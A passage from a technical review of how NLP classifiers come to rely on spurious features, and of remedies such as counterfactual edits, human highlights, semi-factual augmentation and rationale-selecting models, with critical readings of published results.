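Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x1 raises its variance to 3 and leaves the covariances unchanged, so D = 5, β1 = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and β2 = (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The learner now also uses special effects as indirect evidence of the wording, because much talk of effects suggests a large budget, which suggests favourable wording. For noise of variance s, the weights are 3/(3 + 2s) and s/(3 + 2s). As the noise grows, the first weight falls towards zero and the second rises towards one half.

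This is the best policy as long as the link holds. The average squared error is 1.60 with both features and 1.67 with x1 alone. But if large-budget films in another collection prompt less talk of effects instead of more (c = −1), the error of the two-feature rule rises to 1.92, while that of the x1-only rule stays at 1.67.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a deep network trained on a limited number of examples represents text imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement noise, even though the text itself is recorded exactly. For example, a classifier that recognises most opinion words but misses sarcasm has something like a noisy measurement of the reviewer's verdict. They call the analysis speculative and accept that real text is much messier than two separate variables.

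Counterfactual edits remove the problem no matter how noisy x1 is. They pair each value of x2 with both labels, so x2 has no covariance with either x1 or y in the combined data, and β2 is zero.

### When the label causes the features

The arrow can also point the other way, since a reviewer's opinion exists before the review and shapes its words. In this version, the opinion y causes the wording x1, a second hidden variable causes x2, and z influences both y and that second variable. With all coefficients and variances again at 1, the weights without measurement noise are 0.625 on x1 and 0.125 on x2. Adding noise of variance 1 to x1 changes them to 0.45 and 0.18.

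Even perfect measurement therefore no longer stops the learner from giving some weight to other features that carry information about the opinion, because the wording is only an imperfect sign of it. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* uses this causal direction for its linear model because most data for sentiment and NLI arise in this way. In principle, edits still break the link between x2 and the label, because the editor writes as if the reviewer's opinion were reversed and everything else were unchanged.

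Feder and colleagues describe why it matters in practice whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. In patient records, the diagnosis shapes the text, so a model unaffected by a hospital's house style will make predictions that are independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. In content moderation, the text determines the label, so a model unaffected by a confounder will make predictions that are independent of it across all examples. Developers can add either condition to training as a penalty, but they have to know which one applies, and meeting it does not guarantee that the model ignores the confounder.

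### Spurious reliance without noisy measurement

Regularisation, as well as measurement noise, can push a learner toward x2, even when the arrow runs from text to label. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a similar model with many dimensions, where the label depends only on a core feature. To measure spurious reliance, they take an image such as a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and check whether the output still varies with the original label. Plain least squares shows no such reliance on average, but adding ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that engineers use against overfitting, creates it.

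In the worked example, a ridge penalty also acts like noise. With perfect measurement, a penalty of 1 changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.625 and 0.125, just as adding noise of variance 1 to both features would. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on in-domain data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on spurious features. Tuning a model for in-domain accuracy can therefore favor a penalty that makes it rely more on those features.

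The loss function can also lead a model to rely on spurious features. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed data in which one feature always equalled the label. A second feature, on ten times the scale, matched the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 others were noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the second feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

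This kind of training tends toward the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a safe margin. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the classifier could use the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Least squares on the same data would have put all its weight on the exact feature. Learning speed also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a spurious feature is learned faster early in training when it is both frequent and stronger than the core feature.

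So the linear model of Kaushik and colleagues identifies one of several sufficient causes of reliance on spurious features. It is more useful for the prediction they drew from it than as an explanation.

### What noise should do

In the noisy case above, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. We now add extra noise to one feature, during training only. The table gives the new weights and the average squared error on test data without the extra noise.

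| Further noise in training | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error, same link | Error, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| Variance 1 on x1 (causal) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Variance 1 on x2 (spurious) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.61 | 1.80 |

Noise on the causal feature does some harm when the link is unchanged and much more when it is reversed. Noise on the spurious feature does almost no harm when the link is unchanged and helps when it is reversed. If the words people mark are like x1 and the remaining words are like x2, replacing the marked words with random ones should hurt most out-of-domain, while replacing the others should hurt little there or even help.

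Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original film reviews in the 2019 training set, treating the words that editors had changed as marked. They replaced between 10% and 100% of either the marked or the unmarked words with random vocabulary words, and retrained each classifier five times at each level. One classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM) that uses only which words a review contains, not their order. For NLI, they trained BERT on SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the important words. They kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, which left no neutral pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

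The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after every word of one kind was replaced. The out-of-domain data are Yelp reviews for sentiment and two MNLI development sets for NLI.

| Model and training data | In-domain, marked words | In-domain, other words | Out-of-domain, marked words | Out-of-domain, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, reviews | −11.1 | −9.8 | −28.4 | +1.5 |
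| BERT, reviews | −18.4 | −16.1 | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| BERT, sentence pairs | −19.7 | −6.2 | −22.3 and −25.4 | −4.8 and −5.1 |
| BERT, length-matched pairs | −20.3 | −15.1 | −19.5 and −21.7 | −12.2 and −15.0 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction closely. Noise in the marked words and noise in the unmarked words lowered its in-domain accuracy by about the same amount. On Yelp, noise in the marked words brought accuracy down to 51.5%, close to guessing, while noise in the unmarked words raised it slightly. (Kaushik and colleagues give the drop on Yelp as 28.7 points in their text, slightly more than their table implies.) The result is more impressive because a review has far more unmarked words than marked ones, so the noise that did no harm on Yelp destroyed most of the text.

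The contrast is even larger on the revised reviews, where the unedited words point to the wrong label. The SVM's accuracy on these reviews fell from 51.8% to 17.1% when the edited words were random, and rose to 74.3% when the unedited words were random instead.

BERT's results match the linear model's predictions less well. Replacing all the unmarked words lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, although replacing only a tenth of them raised it from 83.7% to 85.4%. The linear model does not predict this drop, which may occur because BERT processes words in context and a review made mostly of random words has little context left.

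For sentence pairs, out-of-domain accuracy fell under both treatments. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the gap between them was large in the first set of pairs because most of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so noise on the highlights destroyed more text. In the last row of the table, which covers pairs where the two counts were within 30% of each other, the gap on MNLI shrinks to about 7 points, and noise on the highlights reduced accuracy roughly as much in-domain as out-of-domain. Accuracy on MNLI had little room to fall, since it started at about 75% and ended near the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, the evidence from NLI is much weaker than the evidence from sentiment.

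The noise test gave mixed results with highlights on another set of film reviews, from 2007. With noise on the highlights, Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, lost 14.0 points in-domain and 26.4 on Yelp. With noise on the other words, it lost 17.3 points in-domain and only 3.9 on Yelp. Kaushik and colleagues describe the 3.9-point change as a gain, but their table shows a fall from 88.6% to 84.7%. The SVM lost 16.9 points on Yelp with noise on the highlights and 14.6 with noise on the other words, a difference of only 2.3 points.

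### Words that a program selects

If a program could find the causal words, nobody would have to pay people to mark them. Kaushik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with words chosen by two automatic methods. The first was attention, the weights a network gives to different words when it combines them. The second was gradient saliency, which measures how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly.

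Words chosen by attention did not follow the pattern. On Yelp, the SVM lost 4.0 points with noise on the selected words and 5.5 with noise on the rest. BERT lost 26.2 points with noise on the rest, while its accuracy stayed around 85% with up to 90% of the selected words replaced. By the logic of the test, attention had left out most of the words that mattered. Saliency matched the prediction for the SVM, which lost 7.7 points on Yelp with noise on the salient words and 1.3 with noise on the rest, but for BERT the result was again the reverse of the prediction.

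The BERT figures need some caution. Replacing a tenth of the words chosen by attention raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews from 82.2% to 91.2%, and replacing a tenth of the other words raised it to 92.3%. Random noise is unlikely to help that much whichever words it replaces. The 82.2% for unaltered text may come from a model trained differently, since it equals the result in the 2019 paper.

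A drop in in-domain accuracy alone is a poor way to find causal words, because spurious features also support accuracy on familiar data. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to write counterfactual edits and specifies which parts of speech the model should change. It treats a part of speech as causal if it accounts for a large enough drop in accuracy. For the SVM, the edited and unedited words contributed nearly equally to in-domain accuracy, and a clear difference between them appeared only on Yelp.

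### What the noise test can establish

The test measures whether what a model learns from a set of words carries over to another source. Causal words should pass, but so would words whose correlation with the label is stable across sources. If angry customers mentioned their order number on every review site, order numbers would pass, even though deleting one wouldn't change how a reader judges the review. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the text and having someone judge whether the label has changed.

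A failed noise test is also ambiguous, because the choice of test data partly determines which words look causal. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. Adding noise to genre words would then lower accuracy on audiobooks, even though genre is spurious.

The test also shows what a model can learn from damaged data, not what a particular model has learned from intact data. Ravuru and Srivastava check the latter more directly. They take examples that contain a suspected cue but have a correct label that contradicts it, such as entailments containing "not", and count how often the trained classifier still predicts the label the cue suggests. If it does so significantly more often than on examples without the cue, they then test the cue with edits.

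### Human edits against style transfer

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a program could replace the human editors. They used four style-transfer systems, published between 2017 and 2020, that are designed to rewrite positive sentences as negative ones, and vice versa, while preserving the content. They then trained four kinds of classifier on the original reviews plus one system's rewrites, and compared them with classifiers trained on the originals plus the human edits.

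The human edits did better in all 48 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. On Amazon, BERT scored 83.3% with the human edits and 78.4% with the best style-transfer system. Kaushik and colleagues write that the automatic rewrites often did better than the same number of additional original texts, but their table shows this in only 8 of the 48 cases, six of them on Twitter.

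The contest is weak evidence on whether causal knowledge has to come from people, because some of the systems failed at the task. BERT trained only on one system's rewrites classified 37.9% of the original reviews correctly, well below chance, which suggests that many rewrites still expressed the old sentiment under the new label. The systems also worked one sentence at a time and cut off long sentences.

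Later systems closed most of the gap between machine and human edits. In *People Make Better Edits*, human edits gave the best accuracy on hate speech from other sources, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Two smaller models often changed a text without changing its label. One turned a remark about disliking "female engineering teachers" into one about "female managers teachers", which is still sexist. Only the human edits had been vetted, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

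### Asking people for the missing variable

In the linear model, the problem comes from an unrecorded variable, z. Edits and highlights work on the text and leave z hidden. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, instead asked people to guess z. Their opening example is a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. It would do badly at a clinic full of former smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. The training data do not record smoking, but a person who reads about a thin patient with heart disease may guess that the patient smoked.

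The method shows annotators an input x together with its label y and asks what else might explain the label. Their free-text answer stands in for the unrecorded variable c. The central assumption is that the label depends on x and c in the same way everywhere, and that only the mix of x and c changes between training and use. Training then looks for model parameters θ that solve:

min over θ, max over Q, of E_Q[ E[ loss(θ; x, y) | x, c ] ]

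Here Q ranges over all subpopulations, defined by x and c, that make up at least a chosen share α of the training data. Training therefore prepares the model for the worst of these subpopulations, for example one made up mostly of smokers. The trained model uses only x, so it doesn't need c to make predictions.

The inner average is taken over the losses of all examples with the same x and c. Without it, the worst subpopulation would just be the examples that the model currently gets wrong, and training would focus on mislabelled and unpredictable cases. Since two annotators rarely write the same sentence, Srivastava and colleagues convert the answers to vectors and assume that similar inputs with similar answers have similar expected losses. The annotators therefore don't need to name the true variable, as long as their answers are similar when its values are similar.

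In a simulation of this mechanism, patients report whether they have symptoms of pregnancy, and some adolescents lie. A clinical measurement is noisy but always reflects the truth. Ordinary least squares, trained mostly on truthful adults, relies on the self-reports for much the same reason that the learner above relied on special effects. It does badly on a group in which 80% lie. The robust objective moves weight to the clinical measurement. This objective doesn't help if the simulated annotator guesses c without seeing the label, because such a guess adds no information beyond x.

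Srivastava and colleagues then had people annotate images of handwritten digits. In the training set, 10% of the images were upside down and another 10% were partly covered. In the test set, all were upside down. The annotators saw 4,000 images with their labels and described in their own words what had been done to each. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the annotations and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the annotations among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from the content of the annotations, not the change of objective.

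The second task was to predict whether a police stop in New York led to an arrest, based on officers' stated reasons. The training data were 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn, and the test data were all from Brooklyn. Annotations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the gain from knowing the true location. Shuffled annotations again gave no gain.

It is less clear whether these annotations captured anything about location. A classifier that guessed the borough from the officers' reasons was 61.3% accurate. Adding the annotators' words raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest label raised it to 65.9%. The annotators had seen that label, so their answers may have mostly repeated it. Shuffling would have destroyed that information too.

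Neither task involved a language model. The classifiers were logistic regressions on pixels and on a checklist of reasons, and the only free text came from the annotators. To apply the method to text, people would also have to guess, from one document at a time, what varies between sources, such as a hospital's house style.

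## Highlighted phrases and human correction when labels are few

The first researchers to train on highlights wanted to reduce the number of labels they needed, not to address distribution shift. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with film reviews from IMDb. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted phrases that gave reasons to see or avoid the film, averaging between eight and nine per review.

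### Contrast documents

For every highlight, a program made a contrast document, which is the same review with that one phrase deleted. The deletion removes some of the evidence for the label, so a good classifier should be less confident about the contrast document than about the original. Zaidan and colleagues added this requirement to a linear SVM, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Let x_i be the word vector of review i, y_i its label (+1 or −1), v_ij the same review without its jth highlight, and w the weights. The first constraint below is the usual one and the second is new:

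w · x_i · y_i ≥ 1 − ξ_i

w · (x_i − v_ij) · y_i ≥ μ(1 − ξ_ij)

The margin μ sets how far confidence should fall. The slack variables ξ, which are never negative, let the SVM violate a constraint at a price, and training minimises:

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij

The difference x_i − v_ij contains only the words that disappear from the review when the highlight is removed, so the new constraint requires their combined weight to favour the correct label. One sample highlight in the annotators' guidelines was "the romance was enchanting". If "the" and "was" also occur elsewhere in the review, only "romance" and "enchanting" disappear, and a positive weight on either word can satisfy the constraint. The highlight narrows the search to these two words, but "romance" is a genre word.

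With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised in-domain accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, measured on 200 other reviews from the same collection. The unmarked text was also useful, since an SVM trained on only the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. At double the time, highlighting and labeling 800 reviews takes about as long as labeling 1,600 without highlights, and the accuracies were close, at 89.3% and 88.5%. Highlighting only half of the 800 took less time and gave nearly the same accuracy, 89.2%.

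Two later studies also examined sentiment classification. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the constraint with a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that highlights chosen by a program helped as much as human ones.

### Keeping the highlights and changing the rest

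In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) use a program that keeps the highlighted phrases in a text, replaces some of the other words and gives the new text the old label. They call the result a semi-factual example because the label would be the same even if the other words were different.

The program makes copies of a review by masking 5% of the unhighlighted words at random, leaving punctuation alone, and having RoBERTa fill the gaps. One negative review contains the sentence "The attempt at a 'lesbian scene' was sad", where the highlighted word "sad" justifies the label. One copy changes "attempt" to "hint", and another changes "lesbian scene" to "kiss scene". All three versions are labeled negative, so the classifier trains on the same label with and without the word "lesbian". The results are sometimes ungrammatical,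 as when "I recommended this film a lot" became "I recommended you film a lot".

Paid annotators highlighted phrases of at most three consecutive words. They had to mark "not great" as a whole instead of just "not", and to leave out numerical ratings because other sites use different scales. Lu and colleagues checked the work and sent back about 9% of the reviews for correction.

### Correcting the phrases that a model relied on

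Random replacement does not depend on what a particular model has learned. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had already proposed a way to use that information. Their program shows a person its prediction and the parts of the input that contributed most to it. If the prediction is right but some of those parts are irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts, and the program adds copies of the example to the training data with those parts changed and the label kept the same.

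Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the label in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy per picture. A simulation stood in for the person and marked every irrelevant part without error. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the copies less weight in that case.

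Lu and colleagues built a similar loop for RoBERTa. After a first round of training, an attribution method removes phrases of one to three words from each training review and measures how much the prediction changes. People then compare the most influential phrases with their own judgement and look for two kinds of error.

A false phrase is one that influenced the model but does not support the label. In the positive sentence "Soylent Green is a wild movie that I enjoyed very much", the model relied on the title. The program replaces every false phrase, so "Soylent Green" becomes "Gang Orange" or "Village Spring" in copies of the sentence.

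A missing phrase is one that supports the label but had little effect on the model's prediction. For example, one review called Robert Urich "a fine actor" who makes a TV movie "believable", but neither "fine" nor "believable" had much effect. The program copies the whole sentence containing the missing phrase into the training set as a separate example with the review's label. The model then retrains on the original reviews and the new examples.

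### Results with 50 and 100 labelled reviews

Lu and colleagues drew 50 reviews at random from the 1,707 that Kaushik and colleagues had used for their edits, and repeated the experiment with ten different draws. For the correction stage, they added the 50 reviews the model was least certain about. Every method in the table used RoBERTa-base. The semi-factual and correction rows have seven generated examples per review. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews. The last four columns show results on out-of-domain tests.

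| Training data | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50, any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50, only unhighlighted words replaced | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 labelled reviews | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| 100, false phrases corrected | 89.9 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
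| 100, missing phrases corrected | 91.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| 100, both corrected | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 labelled reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| 1,707 and their human edits | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

The second row is the most important control for the highlights, because it uses the same word replacement but ignores them. Replacing words regardless of highlighting raised average out-of-domain accuracy by 0.5 points, while replacing only unhighlighted words raised it by 1.8. Simply repeating the 50 reviews eight times lowered accuracy on all five test sets.

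The highlights give a consistent advantage, but it may be partly chance. If the spreads that Lu and colleagues report are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the gap between the second and third rows is less than twice its standard error on every test set. The two treatments were also very similar. Annotators marked about six phrases per review, each at most three words long, so replacing 5% of all words changes less than one highlighted word per copy on average. Even one such change could do harm, for instance if RoBERTa replaced "sad" with "great" in a text that keeps its negative label.

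Correcting both kinds of phrase gained between 0.7 and 1.9 points out-of-domain over 100 plainly labelled reviews. It is harder to say what the correction adds to random replacement. Average out-of-domain accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than in the third row, with twice as many labels, and Lu and colleagues did not try random replacement on 100 reviews. The two corrections had different strengths, with false phrases mattering most on Twitter and missing phrases on IMDb. (The paper's discussion also credits the correction of false phrases with a particular in-domain benefit, but its table puts that version last of the three on IMDb.)

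Training on 100 reviews with corrections gave better results on all four outside sources than training on 1,707 reviews with human edits. The margin was 10.3 points on Twitter, 2.1 on SST-2, 1.3 on Yelp and almost nothing on Amazon. The Twitter margin may owe little to the corrections, because 50 reviews with no highlights also beat the edited data there, by 7.3 points. Something about training RoBERTa on more IMDb reviews hurt it on Twitter, with or without edits. BERT had done far better on Twitter posts in Kaushik and colleagues' own experiments, so the 70.0% here may be a poor baseline. A fairer comparison would have given both methods the same 50 or 100 reviews.

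Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the model's sensitivity fell on the highlighted words. This share rose, as intended, from 42.8% after training on 50 labelled reviews to 56.7% after the corrections. However, the second model was trained on twice as many labels, and the attribution method used to measure the change had also guided the corrections.

### What the highlights cost

Highlighting took 184 seconds per review, compared with about 300 for an edit. Lu and colleagues calculate that their approach is 28 times as efficient as human editing. Faster work accounts for only a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of 17 is the ratio of 1,707 edited reviews to 100 highlighted ones, so it depends on the comparison above. They give no separate figure for the time spent checking the model's phrases.

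When labels are few, the more natural alternative to highlighting is to collect more plain labels. If highlighting doubles the time per review, as it did for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, 50 highlighted reviews take about as long as 100 labelled ones. On that estimate, highlighting was the better use of time, since random replacement with 50 highlighted reviews averaged 86.2% out-of-domain, compared with 85.3% for 100 plain labels.

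In some tasks, such as named entity recognition (finding the people, places and organisations in a text), the labels already mark the important words. *FactMix* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used BERT to replace words outside the names, so that a model would not learn, for example, that whoever "monitored" something in a medical text is a person. The models were trained on a small sample of Reuters news and tested on six other subjects. On technology news, RoBERTa-large's F1 score rose from 51.8% to 74.9%.

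In-domain F1 rose almost as much, from 65.7% to 86.8%, so much of the gain probably came from having more training examples. Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse operation, which keeps the surrounding words and swaps the name for another of the same type. Across four models and six subjects, changing the context beat changing the name in 12 of 24 cases. This is little evidence that varying the supposedly irrelevant words has a special benefit.

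### Which spurious features survive replacement

Suppose 10 of 50 labelled reviews contain the word "horror", 8 of these 10 are negative, and nobody has highlighted the word. Each review gets seven copies with 5% of the unhighlighted words replaced. "Horror" remains in about 95% of the copies of those 10 reviews, whatever their label, so 80% of the texts that contain it are still negative. Counterfactual edits would have lowered this share to 50%.

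Replacing "horror" in every copy, as the correction of false phrases does, also leaves the figure at 80%, because the ten originals are now the only texts with the word. But those ten are now among 400 texts instead of 50, and each has seven copies with the same label and a different word in place of "horror". The model has to classify the copies by something else, which will usually work for the originals too. Targeted replacement should therefore weaken reliance on a single word much more than random replacement does, provided that the attribution method finds the word and a person recognises it as irrelevant.

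Replacing words is less effective against cues that run through a whole text. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) includes a test on Yelp reviews in which low ratings go with Hemingway's style and high ratings with Shakespeare's. Changing one word in twenty leaves either style recognisable, and a model that fills gaps to suit the context may well choose words in the same style. Topic poses the same problem, since a horror review can still mention ghosts after the word "horror" is replaced. The exclamation marks that Joshi and colleagues added as an irrelevant cue would remain, because the program never replaces punctuation.

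Replacing more words may not help. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp when Kaushik and colleagues replaced all the unedited words in its training reviews with random ones.

Over-reliance on negation persists for another reason. Annotators mark "not great" as a unit, so "not" stays in every copy, next to the same word and under the same label. Correcting the over-reliance requires examples in which "not" combines with other words to give a different label, and semi-factual examples never change the label. *CoBA* provides such examples by keeping the suspect words and changing the ones that decide the label, but its program must first identify the suspect words.

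### When highlights are incomplete

Annotators miss some relevant phrases, and this affects the two uses of highlights differently. A contrast constraint applies only to the highlighted phrases, so an unmarked phrase can still get whatever weight the labels support. When Zaidan and colleagues randomly discarded a share of the highlights in every review, the effect was about the same as leaving that share of the reviews unhighlighted. Their results with half the reviews highlighted suggest that losing half the highlights would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point with 1,600 training reviews.

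Generating semi-factual examples means treating every unmarked word as irrelevant. If an annotator overlooks "dull", the program may replace it with "gripping" and still label the copy negative. Numerical ratings are always at risk because annotators were told not to mark them, so a 3 could become an 8 in a negative review. These errors should be rare at a replacement rate of 5%. Correcting missing phrases restores those that the model missed and people noticed, but a phrase that both missed can still be replaced.

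The nearest evidence on how accuracy falls as highlights go missing, which Lu and colleagues did not test, comes from a harsher setting where the model reads only the highlighted text. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave BERT only the highlighted sentences of a reading-comprehension passage, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The gain disappeared when they randomly dropped about 40% of the highlighted words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less. On two other datasets, the model needed more than 90% of the highlighted words. Annotators who are unsure should therefore probably mark too much rather than too little.

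The training method can reduce the harm from omitted highlights. In *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021), discarding up to 30% of the marked words caused only minor losses when the method allowed unmarked words to contribute. The benefit of highlights also depends on the kind of text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that human highlights improved accuracy on full-length film reviews, but not on the short sentences of SST or on comments containing personal attacks. Zaidan and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also trained on full-length film reviews.

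## Selecting the evidence before classifying

In Carton and colleagues' experiment, people had already marked the sentences that BERT read. In ordinary use, a model has to find the evidence itself. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) divides this work between two networks. A selector picks a few words from the text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The two networks are trained together on labels, without human highlights, on the principle that a rationale should be short but still give nearly the same output as the full text.

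### How highlights supervise the selector

For a text x, the selector outputs a mask r̂, which has a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it removes. The classifier reads only the kept words and outputs a label ŷ. If y is the correct label and r is the mask that corresponds to a person's highlights, training can minimise this objective, which comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*:

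loss(ŷ, y) + λ1 · loss(r̂, r) + λ2 · ‖r̂‖

The first part of the loss penalises wrong labels. The rest penalises the selector for departing from the human highlights, weighted by λ1, and for keeping a lot of text, weighted by λ2. When λ1 is zero, the selector learns only from whether its choices help the classifier.

Joint extraction models use highlights to train a single network that reads the whole text, predicts its label, and tags each word as evidence or not. Learning to tag may improve the network's internal representation of the text, but irrelevant words can still affect the label because the network doesn't remove them.

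A selector offers stronger protection in principle. If it drops "horror", the classifier cannot use the genre, and if it skips an inserted sentence, the classifier receives the same words as before. But the selector is also a trained network, and it processes the whole text, so it may keep the inserted sentence or drop evidence that the classifier cannot then recover.

Inserted text and a new domain test different abilities. An insertion leaves the original evidence in place, so a perfect selector would restore the original answer. In a new domain the evidence changes, so a selector trained on film reviews has to pick out praise for a blender, and the classifier has to classify it correctly.

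### Film-review highlights and other domains

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested models under domain shift. For sentiment, they trained on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. For NLI, they used 6,318 highlighted SNLI pairs, half entailments and half contradictions. They fine-tuned BERT and ELECTRA, a similar pretrained model, with five random seeds for each condition.

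They compared a model trained on labels alone with a joint model and a selection model. The selection model is trained in stages. First, a classifier trained on full texts scores each word's importance. An extractor then uses these scores and the human highlights to learn which words to keep. Finally, a new classifier is trained on the kept words. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for NLI.

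| Test data | BERT, labels | BERT, joint | BERT, selection | ELECTRA, labels | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (in-domain) | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| SST-2 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Twitter | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
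| SNLI (in-domain) | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

On sentiment, selection produced the largest gains, up to 15.7 points for ELECTRA on Yelp, although its in-domain accuracy did not change. Almost all the gains were on Amazon and Yelp. On Twitter, selection did slightly worse than labels alone, perhaps because a tweet has little irrelevant text to remove. The joint model's gains were smaller but more widespread.

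Highlighting everything was unnecessary. With highlights on only 300 of the 1,200 reviews, the joint BERT model averaged 82.8% on the four outside sources, compared with 80.4% when all the reviews had them. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the balance between the two loss terms was better by accident. (They also report gains of about 6% for both models on Amazon and Yelp with a quarter of the highlights, but in their table BERT's accuracy on Yelp only rises from 86.8% to 86.9%.)

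They also trained an SVM with Zaidan and colleagues' contrast constraints, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 55.7% to 74.8%. But the baseline was weak. Without highlights, this SVM got 75.2% in-domain, while Zaidan and colleagues had reached 88.5% with 1,600 reviews from the same collection.

Katakkar and colleagues did not train an extractor without the highlights, so it is unclear how much of the selection model's gain came from human knowledge. Dropping most of a long review might help even without human guidance on what to drop.

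For NLI, highlights did not improve performance on MNLI with either method, and selection lowered in-domain performance by 11 points. Katakkar and colleagues point to the vocabulary, since annotators highlighted 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the NLI data. "Amazing" is praise in most reviews, but "black" supports a contradiction only if the premise says something like "white". A list of important words is therefore much less informative for NLI, where the label depends on how the words relate.

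The highlights also strengthened a shortcut for models that concentrate on them, because word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a better sign of entailment in the highlighted words than in the full text. Katakkar and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words the two share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. It averaged 0.25 for entailments and 0.16 for contradictions in the full text, compared with 0.30 and 0.09 among highlighted words alone. Counterfactual edits to SNLI had a similar side effect.

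Their explanation for the sentiment gains is less convincing. They suggest that highlighted words keep their meaning on other sites. Of the highlighted words that also occur on Yelp, 65% go with the same label there. For Amazon, the share is only 48%, about chance for two labels, yet BERT's largest gain was on Amazon. They also note that other researchers found gains on MNLI when they used highlights to guide a model's attention instead of selecting words.

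### When someone inserts a distracting sentence

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, kept the domain the same and added a sentence to each test text. Three of their five datasets use passages. The task in FEVER is to judge whether the passage supports a claim, in MultiRC to judge whether a proposed answer is right, and in SQuAD to locate the answer to a question. The other two datasets contain reviews labeled for a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness.

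Adding random words or an arbitrary Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only one or two points. The harder insertions resembled the question or carried the opposite sentiment. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the program added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. "The tea looks horrible" was added to a positive beer review.

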